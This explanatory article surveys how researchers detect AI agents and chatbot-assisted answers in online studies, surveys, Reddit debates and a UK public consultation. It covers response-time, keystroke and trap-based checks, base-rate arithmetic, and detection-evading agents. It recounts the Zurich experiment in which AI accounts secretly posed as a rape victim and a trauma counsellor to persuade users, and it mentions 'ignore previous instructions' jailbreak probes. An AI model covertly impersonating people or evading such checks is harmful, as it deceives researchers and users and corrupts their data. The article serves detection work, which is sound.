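Careless people can fail tests based on the capacity signatures that no agent reproduced, such as recognising images, and stronger models may pass them. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, which reproduced every signature in the image experiment that could be tested and scored far higher than the inexpensive models on foraging. It completed only one session per experiment, too few to show how reliably it would repeat these results. Still, a test that depends on agents performing badly is likely to stop working as models improve.

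The agents matched human response times less well than human preferences. They were up to about twelve times slower than people, mainly because the model had to process a screenshot before each response. This delay depends largely on the speed of the computers running the model, so the researchers looked at relative speed within a session instead. Seven signatures involved relative speed, such as responding faster after some practice or when one option is clearly better. The agents reproduced them in only 30 of 217 testable cases (14%), compared with 5 of 70 (7%) for a program that pressed keys at random.

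A designer can't yet turn the 14% into a test, because nobody has measured the equivalent rate in people. No human participants completed *CogArena*'s versions of the experiments. The expected patterns come from earlier studies, many of which found them in group averages, and one person's session may be too short or noisy to show them. For example, if 40% of people's sessions showed a given relation, a rule that flagged everyone without it would wrongly flag the other 60%. One of the seven relations was also unfair to the agents, because it concerned the direction of moving dots, which a single screenshot doesn't show.

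The results for a single agent also varied widely between sessions. Of 139 combinations of model and signature, 60 passed in some sessions and failed in others. A real participant normally takes part only once, so the result for one signature will often depend on chance.

Many of the agents would not have contaminated a real study. Only 167 of the 400 sessions passed all five checks for completion, and 191 of the others ended because the agent wrongly declared the experiment finished. The researchers had switched off the time limits on responses. With the usual limits, slow agents would have missed many trials, which would have made them easier to spot but would not have shown how they make decisions.

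### The response-time dispute of 2026

In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (February 2026) challenged psychologists' long-held view that response times are hard to fake because they depend on human eyes and hands. They suspected that several of the 39 Prolific participants in one of their experiments were bots. The experiment was a Posner cueing task, in which a cue correctly or incorrectly indicates where a target will appear.

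The researchers simulated bots by drawing response times from a bell curve, with each response independent of the one before. They then compared every participant with the simulation on three markers:

- The shape of the distribution. People's response times have a long tail of slow responses, while the simulated ones are symmetrical.
- The relation between average and spread. In conditions where people are slower, their times also vary more.
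- Autocorrelation, the tendency of a slow response to follow another slow one. People show some, and the simulated bots show none.

Several participants resembled the simulated bots on at least one marker, though the suspicious signs did not all occur in the same individuals. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots may differ in sophistication, and they called on researchers to screen all online response-time data this way, including published data. But the same pattern could arise if all 39 participants were human, because a few are likely to look unusual on one of the three markers. The simulated bots were also based on assumptions about how bots behave, and the researchers had not compared their participants with any real agents.

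In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data and compared them with data from a similar task that people had done offline. He concluded that the concerns were unfounded and warned against inferring bots from behavioural measures alone. He also argued that building a bot for a particular task would cost more than it could earn.

The original group, Özüdoğru, Van der Stigchel and colleagues (2026), accepted the statistical point in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, writing that Chetverikov had "convincingly demonstrated" that the markers could not establish the presence of bots in their data. They then argued that agents could take part in such experiments, whether or not any had done so yet. As evidence, they provided videos of bots, created through prompting alone, completing three typical tasks. This weakens Chetverikov's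 economic argument, because a bot that takes only a few prompts to create costs little. The videos show that the bots could complete the tasks, which is easier than producing data that look human.

In *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test*, Huskey, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how human an AI agent's data could look. The test uses differences in response time to measure three aspects of attention: how much a warning that a target is coming speeds up responses (alerting), how much knowing where it will appear speeds them up (orienting), and how much distracting symbols around it slow them down (executive control). The agent completed the test on a live website, and the researchers compared its results with those of 796 people at three universities.

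| Measure | The agent's result | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting | 65.1 ms | Within the human range |
| Orienting | 52.1 ms | Within the human range |
| Executive control | 72.6 ms | Within the human range |
| Departure from a bell curve | 0.09 standard deviations below the human average | Within the human range |
| Long tail of slow responses | 0.77 standard deviations below the human average | Within the human range |
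| Autocorrelation | Present | Higher than in people |
| Number of peaks in the distribution | Two | Unusual |

All three attention scores look human, so a test based on the effects this experiment was designed to measure would not have detected the agent. Neither would a test based on the shape of the distribution. Autocorrelation did set the agent apart, but it was higher than in humans, not lower as Van der Stigchel and colleagues had proposed, so a screen that flagged only low autocorrelation would have missed this agent. The second peak came from trials on which the agent at first failed to detect something on the screen, and a more reliable agent might not produce one.

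Reaching that performance took seven revisions of the agent's code and a lot of work specific to this one experiment. Huskey and colleagues therefore think that widespread use of such agents in complex response-time tasks is unlikely in the near term, though they expect building them to get easier as tools improve. Their experience supports Chetverikov's view of the effort required, for now. The group that made the videos needed only prompts but did not show that the results would pass as human.

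This evidence does not establish how many agents take part in online studies. Litman traced most bad data to people in studies that ran between 2018 and 2023, according to the Association for Psychological Science, so they predate the spread of such agents. More recently, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed its AI detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Unlike the response-time markers, these tests had first been tried on known agents and verified people.

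### Effects tied to the material

An agent may match people's average response times and still speed up or slow down in the wrong places. Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues tested this in *Of Bots and Men* with a maze task, a reading experiment in which participants build a sentence one word at a time by choosing which of two words can come next. The researchers asked an agent to do the experiment as a person would.

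The agent's average speed and accuracy closely resembled people's, but it exaggerated the pauses people make at the ends of sentences. Unlike people, it did not slow down at a point in a complex sentence where a theory of memory predicts difficulty.

The researchers then built two classifiers. The first was trained only on human data and flagged unusual sessions. It caught every agent session, but about two-thirds of the sessions it flagged were human (a precision of 0.35). Adding the second, which was also trained on agent data, removed all the errors. When the researchers told the agent to imitate people on every measure used for detection, the classifiers still caught 90% of its sessions and flagged no humans.

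These results are encouraging, but they come from one experiment and one kind of agent. The first classifier probably better reflects what happens when a designer has no examples of the agents in a study. Being unusual isn't enough to identify an AI, as Chetverikov had argued, because many people are unusual too.

### Mouse movements and keystrokes

Researchers can also record how a participant operates the computer, without running a psychological experiment. *FP-Agent* (2026) measured the typing of people and of several AI browsing agents. People left an average of 120 milliseconds between keystrokes, with a standard deviation of 79. The four agents with reported figures averaged between 0.6 and 9.5 milliseconds, all with standard deviations below 1. This difference is far larger than any of the cognitive differences. The time each key stayed down separated them less clearly, at 67 milliseconds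 for ChatGPT's agent and 97 for people.

Mouse movements can be just as revealing. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agents had done other tasks on the web, so a detector might have learned only that anyone who types is an agent. The researchers therefore removed the measures of typing and scrolling. A detector using the remaining measures, mostly of mouse movement, identified agents equally well.

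These traces help only if the detector uses them. In Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, OpenAI's Operator agent clicked the exact centre of its targets and repeatedly pasted text, yet Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gave it a high "human" score.

Mouse and keyboard traces mostly reflect the software that operates the browser, so an update to that software could suddenly change them even if the model stayed the same. Cognitive process measures depend more on how the model makes decisions, so they may stay useful longer, but they take more of each participant's time. Both kinds of measure can also mislead in ordinary cases. Someone who dictates or pastes answers may leave traces like an agent's, and someone who retypes a chatbot's answers from another screen will leave human traces.

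## Deciding whether a flagged respondent is a bot

Suppose 1,000 respondents complete a survey and 10 of them are AI agents. One question invites a fallacy that 95% of agents and 15% of people avoid, and the researcher flags everyone who avoids it. This flags nine or ten of the agents and about 149 of the 990 people, so only 6% of the 158 flagged respondents are AI.

The test does badly because people outnumber agents by 99 to 1. Bayes' rule takes this into account by combining the test result with the base rate, which is the share of all respondents who are in fact AI:

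odds that a flagged respondent is an AI = (number of AIs / number of people) × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the respondent is an AI than if it is a person. Here it is 95/15, or about 6.3. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 10/990 gives odds of 0.064 to 1, or a 6% probability that the respondent is an AI.

Even these figures overstate how well the test works. In the experiment by Imannezhad and colleagues, people avoided the conjunction error in 41.5% of judgments and GPT-5 in 81.2%, a likelihood ratio of only 2. One such question would flag 8 agents and 411 people, so 2% of the flagged respondents would be AI.

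More questions help if each one adds new information. If people's answers to three questions like the one in the example were independent, only 0.3% of people would avoid all three fallacies, compared with 86% of agents. The researcher would flag about 9 agents and 3 people, so 72% of the flagged respondents would be AI. But someone who knows the conjunction rule will probably apply it every time. Suppose that 5% of people always avoid the fallacy and everyone else avoids it about 11% of the time. Overall, 15% of people still avoid the fallacy on a single question, but 5% now avoid it on all three, and the share of AIs among flagged respondents drops to 15%. With ten questions, the share would fall to 11%, because the same 5% of people would avoid every fallacy but only 60% of agents would.

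The same arithmetic applies to process measures. An AUC of 0.88, the average for a single task in the study by Rmus and colleagues, roughly corresponds to catching 80% of agents while wrongly flagging 20% of people. Among 10 agents and 990 people, that would flag 8 agents and 198 people, so 4% of those flagged would be AI. The stricter cut-off, which catches half of the agents and wrongly flags 5% of people, would raise that share to 9%.

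The last four columns of the table show the probability that a flagged respondent is an AI at different base rates.

| Test | AIs caught | People wrongly flagged | 1% AI | 5% AI | 15% AI | 40% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fallacy question | 95% | 15% | 6% | 25% | 53% | 81% |
| Detector with an AUC of 0.88 | 80% | 20% | 4% | 17% | 41% | 73% |
| Three questions, some people avoid every fallacy | 86% | 5% | 15% | 47% | 75% | 92% |
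| Three questions, independent answers | 86% | 0.3% | 72% | 93% | 98% | 99% |

If 1% of respondents are AIs, a test needs a likelihood ratio of 891 for a flagged respondent to be 90% likely to be an AI. A test that catches every AI reaches that ratio only if it wrongly flags at most about one person in 900. To show that the false-positive rate is that low, a designer would have to test about 2,700 verified people without flagging any of them.

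### How often people use a chatbot

The base rate depends on whether the researcher is counting agents that complete whole studies or people who ask a chatbot for help. The evidence is better on people who ask for help.

To observe chatbot use directly, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, collected the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They looked for chats that took place while a participant was working on a study, then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. The model's classifications matched a human coder's on 88 of 100 submissions.

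The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Participants had used ChatGPT on 7,100 of them (1.00%), and the rate did not detectably rise over the period, but 68% of participants had used it on a study at least once. This helps explain why surveys asking people whether they use AI give figures above 1%. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), for example, 6% of German Prolific participants said they used AI to write responses or select answers.

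The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, made 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions, but the study's figures imply that only about 5.5% of their own submissions were assisted. A participant's record of past AI use is therefore informative, but it is weak evidence of whether any particular submission was assisted.

The relevant base rate for a missing-bias test is lower than 1%. About half of the assisted submissions, or roughly 0.5% of all submissions, involved help with knowledge, comprehension or reasoning, the kind that could remove a fallacy. Participants also tended to consult ChatGPT on particular answers rather than throughout. At a base rate of 0.5%, only 3% of respondents flagged by the single fallacy question would have used AI.

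The 1% figure could be too high, because Sehgal and colleagues studied only regular ChatGPT users, who probably use it on studies more than other participants do. It could also be too low, because 76.5% of those users used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers did not collect those histories.

Rates also vary by task and platform. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports that AI use approaches one third in text-heavy crowd work. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants in 2025 suggested that about 9% had submitted text from a chatbot or another outside source. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk, but they had only about 50 people in each group and no independent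 way to confirm their suspicions.

### How many agents take part

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) looked for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, using a check for automated software. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses were of poor quality and looked more like the output of older scripted bots than of language models. Bradley (2026), in *The AI agent debate in online research*, reports that when the researchers ran real AI agents through the survey, the agents matched or outperformed people on nearly every quality measure.

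Prolific has a large commercial interest in this result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the company funded the study, developed the check and employs two of the authors. Bradley is its chief executive. Prolific sells researchers access to participants and promises to refund twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent. Sean Westwood declined an invitation to join the study and objected that outsiders can't verify its claims without access to the check. Natalia Pinzón, an outside expert on survey integrity, called the analysis "rigorous".

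*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports higher figures. The study flagged anyone who failed at least one of its five best tests, which was 6% of respondents on Prolific, 41% on MTurk and between 9% and 20% on five other platforms. Of the 211 people tested in person, 2.4% failed, which gives the false-positive rate. To estimate the AI share, a researcher can subtract the false-positive rate from the failure rate, then divide by the hit rate minus the false-positive rate. If the tests catch every AI respondent (a hit rate of 100%), the estimate is 3.7% for Prolific and 40% for MTurk. The Prolific sample had only 200 respondents, so its result is compatible with anything from no AI to about 8%.

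These estimates probably overcount agents. A person at home could fail a test by pasting text or looking up an answer, which was harder to do in front of a research assistant. Prolific's check looks for automated software and would not count such people. This may explain much of the gap between the two studies, but the base rate on the middle-ranking platforms could still be anywhere from 1% to 20%. Both studies found by far the most flagged responses on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

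### The dispute over contamination

In 2025, Westwood built an agent whose logically coherent responses could pass for a person's. In a 2026 letter, he and Samuel Frederick used typing speed and pasting to identify AI use on an actual platform. Sehgal and colleagues report that the letter put AI assistance at 4.4% and projected that this would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. An error of that size could decide a close poll. Westwood also told the Association for Psychological Science that profit-seeking groups could build almost undetectable tools. If he is right, a low count of detected agents does not show that few are present.

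Rothschild and colleagues object that the 4.4% figure measures people getting help from AI, so it has little bearing on the danger posed by autonomous agents. They see no sign that Westwood and Frederick first used the established methods for discouraging and screening out such help, so a typical researcher would probably find less of it. They also point out that the letter did not include the questionnaire, the sampling procedure or the analysis, so readers cannot tell AI use from measurement error. Completing one survey is also much easier for an agent than lasting inside a managed panel.

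In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon adds the economic argument that surveys pay little, platforms allow one account per person, and an account caught cheating loses its earnings. He also notes that Westwood never compared his agent's answers with those of real people.

Gordon, one of Rothschild's co-authors, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had published Westwood's work but rejected their reply in May 2026, and they released it as submitted.

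Rothschild and colleagues have the stronger case on how common AI use is. Sehgal and colleagues observed a rate less than a quarter of 4.4% across many kinds of study. The projected distortion also seems to depend on an unusual question. If AI-assisted answers make up 4.4% of the total and simply mix with the rest, they must differ from the other answers by about 52 points to shift a percentage by 2.3 points.

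Westwood has the stronger case on the limits of detection. In the seven-platform study, an agent whose designer knew all the tests was never caught, while the tests always caught six agents whose designers did not know them. The undetected agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and would have lost money because it cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1.

*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) interprets the same study as evidence that agents are "already corrupting" the surveys that societies rely on. That is plausible for MTurk, but on Prolific the failure rate was not significantly higher than among people tested in person. A designer could reasonably assume a base rate of about 1% on a closely managed platform, and should repeat the calculation with 0.5% and 5%.

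### Who is wrongly flagged

If 1% of respondents are bots, most of the respondents flagged by a missing-bias test are people. Many of them will be flagged because they are numerate, recognise the question from a psychology course or an earlier survey, or already know the answer to a question meant to test anchoring.

How numeracy affects the false-positive rate depends on the test's design. A test that shows both versions of one framing problem tends to flag thoughtful people as bots. But Reyna and colleagues (2025) found a framing effect even in certified public accountants, who saw a different story for each version. A designer therefore can't predict the false-positive rate from participants' education alone.

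Any group that shows a bias less often than the benchmark sample will receive more false flags. If 40% of a group avoid the fallacy, instead of 15%, its members are 2.7 times as likely to be flagged, and the probability that a flagged member is an AI falls from 6% to 2%. This could affect autistic people, for example, if they respond to wording or context differently from the benchmark sample. A designer who recruits mainly from one group should measure that group's false-positive rate rather than assume it is typical or unusual.

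Mistaken exclusions matter more in small studies of people whom research often overlooks. *'For the First Time, I Felt Seen'*, a study of autistic young adults on social media, removed three responses "out of caution" because their content was very similar on every question. Two also had similar time stamps. This similarity is better evidence than a missing bias, since one person's careful reasoning can't make the answers from several accounts match. Nothing suggests that the three responses were genuine, but the researchers couldn't rule that out.

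Regular participants face repeated tests. Participants in Sehgal and colleagues' study averaged about 1,750 submissions each. If every study used a test with a 2.4% false-positive rate, people with that many submissions would collect about 42 false flags each on average. With a missing-bias test, most would fall on the same people, because someone who avoids a fallacy once is likely to avoid it again. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining quality signals across studies to find habitual AI users. That makes sense for signals such as pasted text, but repeated flags for good reasoning would make a numerate person look increasingly suspicious without adding any evidence.

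Falsely accusing a respondent of being a bot can have serious consequences. Gordon lists permanent exclusion, lost earnings and blacklisting across platforms as deterrents to fraud, and all three would harm an honest respondent just as much. Rilla and colleagues warn that people who are repeatedly misclassified may lose trust in research and put less effort into their answers.

Removing flagged people can also damage the data. In the opening example, the researcher would discard 15% of the real participants to remove nine or ten agents, and the remaining sample would be less numerate. If the study is about the same fallacy, the result becomes circular, because excluding everyone who didn't commit the fallacy raises its rate among real participants from 85% to 100%.

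### Checks that can support a bias test

A second test is most useful when it wrongly flags different people than the first does. Cognitive traps, which are easy for people and hard for current agents, complement a missing-bias test well because the people who fail them are mostly careless, whereas those who fail a missing-bias test may be careful.

The Cognitive Trap Framework, which Affonso developed in *Detecting Vision-Enabled AI Respondents in Behavioral Research Through Cognitive Traps*, turns known weaknesses of models that process images into survey questions. One question shows two lines that resemble the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, but in this version one line really is longer. The traps caught 97.1% of 526 agent runs and wrongly flagged 4.1% of 1,007 Prolific participants. Ordinary attention checks caught only 2.3% of the agents.

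*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes Prolific's comparison of traps with six other methods. Five agents, including one Prolific designed to avoid detection, each took a survey 25 times, and 125 people each took it once. Three visual traps caught every agent run but also flagged 29% of the people, about seven times Affonso's rate. Part of the difference may come from the scoring rule. If about 11% of people fail each trap and these failures are independent, about 29% will fail at least one of the three.

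The people in Prolific's test had the platform's highest approval ratings, so a more typical sample might fail more often. Prolific's own check had a perfect result, flagging none of the 125 people, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.4%. At that rate, if 1% of respondents were AI, only 30% of those flagged would be AI.

Another option is an image that makes sense only when it moves. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (Bleeker and Gotsch, 2025) hides a number in a pattern of random black and white dots. The number looks identical to its background in any single frame, but people can see it because the two move differently. Of 182 managers recruited through Prolific, 181 entered the right number, taking 10.7 seconds on average. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every time, even after an explanation of how the image worked.

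Both models are now out of date, and Bleeker and Gotsch gave them the video directly instead of testing agents in a survey. Bleeker and Gotsch also advise warning participants before showing it, because they have not established whether the moving pattern could trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. People with poor eyesight would need an alternative to this test and to the visual traps.

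The table compares the checks. The last column assumes that 1% of respondents are AI.

| Check | Source | AI runs caught | People wrongly flagged | Flagged respondents who are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive traps | Affonso | 97.1% | 4.1% | 19% |
| Three visual traps | Gordon | 100% | 29% | 3% |
| Mouse tracking | Gordon | 94% | 4% | 19% |
| reCAPTCHA score | Gordon | 96% | 7% | 12% |
| Prolific's authenticity check | Gordon | 100% | 0% (none of 125) | 100%, or 30% if the false-positive rate is 2.4% |
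| Consistency checks | Gordon | 30% | 15% | 2% |
| Attention checks | Gordon | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| Reverse shibboleths | Gordon | 47% | 31% | 2% |
| Five combined tests | *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | 100% of off-the-shelf agents with simple instructions | 2.4% | 30% |
| Moving image | Bleeker and Gotsch | 100% of tries by two models from 2025 | 0.5% | 65% |

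No check with a measured false-positive rate above zero is enough by itself to justify accusing an individual. The low score for consistency checks is also a reason not to assume that agents are always more coherent than people. These checks compared answers about personal preferences, such as whether someone likes working alone. People were consistent 85% of the time, while the agents ranged from 27% to 91%.

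A hit rate is much less useful without a human comparison. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's Operator agent take a survey 100 times and found several signs that reliably identified it, such as pasted text. But no people took the survey, so the study can't show how many would display the same signs.

Combining a missing-bias test with cognitive traps could help a great deal. Suppose the researcher flags only respondents who avoid all three fallacies and also fail Affonso's traps. About 50 of the 990 people avoid the fallacies, and if 4.1% of them fail the traps, 2 people remain. About 8 of the 10 agents also remain, so 80% of the flagged respondents are AI. If the traps instead have the 29% false-positive rate from Prolific's test, that share falls to 37%. Nobody has yet given both tests to the same people and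 agents, so the combined error rate is unknown. It could be lower than this calculation suggests, because careful people should fail fewer traps than average.

The panel company Conjointly has applied Bayes' rule to traps in a real survey. Gasior (2026), in *We went looking for survey bots. Here's what we found*, reports the results for 200 American respondents who had already passed the company's usual quality checks. With an assumed base rate of 5%, eight of them were more likely than not to be AI, and with 25%, 16 were. Because the count depends on the assumed base rate, a researcher should report results for several base rates.

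Half of the 8 suspects had also completed the survey unusually fast, compared with 7% of the other respondents, and Gasior concluded that most of the 8 were probably inattentive people. The calculation had considered only two possibilities, an AI or a typical person. An inattentive person fails several traps for the same reason, so each extra failure looks like new evidence of AI when it is mainly further evidence of inattention. A calculation with three groups (AIs, attentive people and inattentive people) would reduce this error.

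Researchers can also interview suspicious respondents. In 2022, Webb and Tangney concluded that fewer than 3% of their MTurk responses came from people. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Leib Litman of CloudResearch later invited respondents who looked like bots to video interviews and found real people. An interview shows that a person controls the account, but that person may still have had help with some answers.

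### A procedure for handling flags

1. Before collecting data, write down the cut-off, the range of plausible base rates and what will happen to flagged responses. A researcher who chooses the cut-off afterwards can, even without meaning to, choose the one that gives the preferred result.

2. Run current agents and verified people through the finished survey. The people should resemble the intended participants in education, survey experience and any other characteristic that might affect the bias. If the test flags none of them, use 3 divided by the number of people tested as a cautious false-positive rate.

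3. Calculate the probability that a flagged respondent is an AI at each base rate. If it is below 50% at the most plausible one, use the test only to compare groups or to decide which responses to examine further.

4. Before treating any individual as an AI, require evidence of a different kind, such as a failed trap, an automated browser or answers that match another account's. A second fallacy question does not count, because the same people tend to avoid both. Where possible, ask the respondent for an explanation.

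5. Report the main results with and without the flagged responses, along with the number removed. In the seven-platform study, MTurk respondents rated the use of AI in surveys as more ethical than people tested in person did (2.33 against 0.86), and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the flagged responses. In a study of judgment or reasoning, keep the flagged responses in the main analysis unless independent evidence supports removing them, because the exclusions could create the effect.

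6. Do not refuse payment, reject a submission or report an account because of a bias score alone. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, whether or not they suspected AI use. Paying everyone does weaken deterrence, and current practice already provides little: researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 with a payment decision where the instructions had clearly banned AI. A researcher who wants to enforce such a ban should state it in advance, rely on direct evidence such as a record of pasted chatbot text, and give the participant a chance to appeal.

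## Looking for covert AI in forums and public consultations

The tests described so far require someone to control the questions. A forum moderator, or an official reading replies to a public consultation, has much less control. Everyone usually sees the same wording, so there are no different versions to compare. Authors choose their own topics and may post only once or twice. Most of what they write is opinion, so there is no correct answer to measure errors against.

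A commenter might argue that cities should ban cars from their centres and support this with the story of one injured child. The story may reflect the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, or the writer may know the statistics and expect a story to persuade more people. If the comment cites accident rates instead, it doesn't show the bias, but its author could be an AI, a traffic engineer, or someone who makes the error on other topics. An observer would need to know how often people show the bias when writing about that topic in that forum, and would need several posts in which the author had a chance to show it.

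### The r/changemyview experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these debates from 34 accounts.

In their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers describe assigning posts at random to three conditions. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content. When the team wrote the draft, the accounts had commented on 1,061 posts, and the team analysed the 478 that had not been deleted. In the first condition, the models received only the post, and their comments earned deltas in 17% of cases. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation,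 as inferred by another model from the poster's history, and the rate was 18%. In the third, the researchers used a model further trained on comments that had earned deltas, and the rate was 9%. The rate for other users' comments was 3%.

According to the draft, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. The forum learned of the experiment only because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators told users on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

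The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to oppose publication. The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, but said it had no legal power to prevent publication. The university considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, issued "formal legal demands" against the researchers.

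### Signals that could have revealed the accounts

A search for missing biases would probably have failed. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that became public and found cues associated with human biases in many of them. For example, 43.8% relied on the availability heuristic, and 20.4% generalised from a few cases. A language model labelled the comments, and its labels matched those of two human annotators about 95% of the time on a sample of 400. The study did not apply the same procedure to human comments, so it is unclear whether people would have shown these biases more or less often.

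Only 1.4% of the comments were coded as showing base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. The figure may be low because forum debates rarely include a base rate, and the coding rules allowed this label only where the context supplied one.

The comments stood out more for their content. About 75% cited outside sources, 65% appealed to personal experience and 93% expressed disagreement. In earlier studies of human counter-arguments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority, and agreement was about as common as disagreement. Jaidka and Ahmed call these differences the agents' "discursive signature". The forum's rules do not explain the frequent claims to authority, but they may explain some of the disagreement, because every direct reply to a post must challenge it. Nearly all the comments were probably direct replies, since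 the 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads.

Other patterns appear only when the accounts are viewed together. Half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long, a narrow range for the 33 supposedly unrelated accounts in the released data. The accounts also seldom commented twice in a thread, although the forum exists for debate. Each account claimed a personal identity or experience in about 20 comments on average, so a suspicious reader had many chances to look for contradictions. But these patterns are easier to see in hindsight, and without human comments from the same threads, it is impossible to tell how many ordinary users would share them.

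Reddit's automated spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The other 13 were still active when the moderators made their announcement. Such filters can remove an account without anyone realising that an AI is behind it.

### What text detectors miss

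AI-text detectors can scan a forum without questioning anyone. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) applied one called Fast-DetectGPT to posts from 2022 to 2024 in 51 Reddit forums, including r/changemyview. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether a language model assigns an unusually high probability to a text's wording compared with slight variations of it. Because short texts give unreliable results, the researchers kept only comments of at least 250 tokens. This left 9.0 million of 38.1 million comments, so the study could not assess about three quarters of them.

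Discussion forums had the lowest rates of AI text, at most 1.28% in any month. But the researchers had set a strict threshold to reduce false alarms, which meant missing more AI text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) later found that in Reddit comments the same detector was reliable for only one of the models tested, GPT-4o. The Zurich researchers had also used models from Anthropic and Meta. A low count from this detector is therefore weak evidence that a forum has few covert AI participants.

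### Questioning a suspect

A moderator or user who suspects an account is run by AI can also talk to it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) measured how well people can identify an AI this way. Interrogators exchanged text messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The study recruited 126 students and 158 Prolific participants and analysed 1,023 of these games.

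Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human in 73% of games when the model had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, and in 36% when it did not. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 56% and 38%. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games. Reversing every verdict about GPT-4.5 with a persona would have made interrogators right 73% of the time. The conversations evidently contained differences between the model and people, but interrogators tended to interpret them the wrong way round.

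Most interrogators made small talk or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the other side reacted, or tried a typical "jailbreak", such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least helpful. Interrogators also tended to be right when they identified the person by a lack of knowledge, for instance because one of the two didn't know something any AI should.

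That last finding supports the idea behind a missing-bias test, since human limitations helped identify the human. But interrogators chose their own questions, so those who used the more successful approaches may have been better judges. A model can also pretend not to know something.

Experience may not help much. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that people who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate, but the 2025 study found no consistent benefit from knowing about language models or using chatbots often. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4.5, so moderators should not expect to identify them reliably through casual conversation.

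### The UK vaping consultation

In late 2023, the UK government asked the public about its plans to phase out smoking and reduce vaping among young people. It received 118,756 responses and classified 90,835 of them (76%) as fraudulent submissions by bots, according to *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). These responses contained data that the online form would not have produced if filled in by hand. Many were duplicates, and they arrived at high frequency from a few IP addresses.

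Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the case in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) summarises their findings, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives more detail. None of the flagged responses contained free text. All but two answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Including the flagged responses would have made 81.3% of respondents appear to oppose the restrictions, when 79.6% of the remaining respondents were in favour.

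The evidence came from technical records and from the similarity of some 90,000 responses. A bias test could not have contributed, because three multiple-choice answers about vaping policy include no estimates, gambles or probabilities in which an error could appear. Someone who opposes a ban and heard about the consultation on social media is also a plausible respondent.

Maani and Gilmore could not verify the government's classification. The health department refused their request for all the responses because of the cost, and later withheld the metadata under legal exemptions. It released only the content of the flagged responses, so the researchers could not check their timing or IP addresses, or establish who had sent them. The *Guardian* described the bots as AI, but the paper does not identify the technology, and a simple script could have ticked the same boxes.

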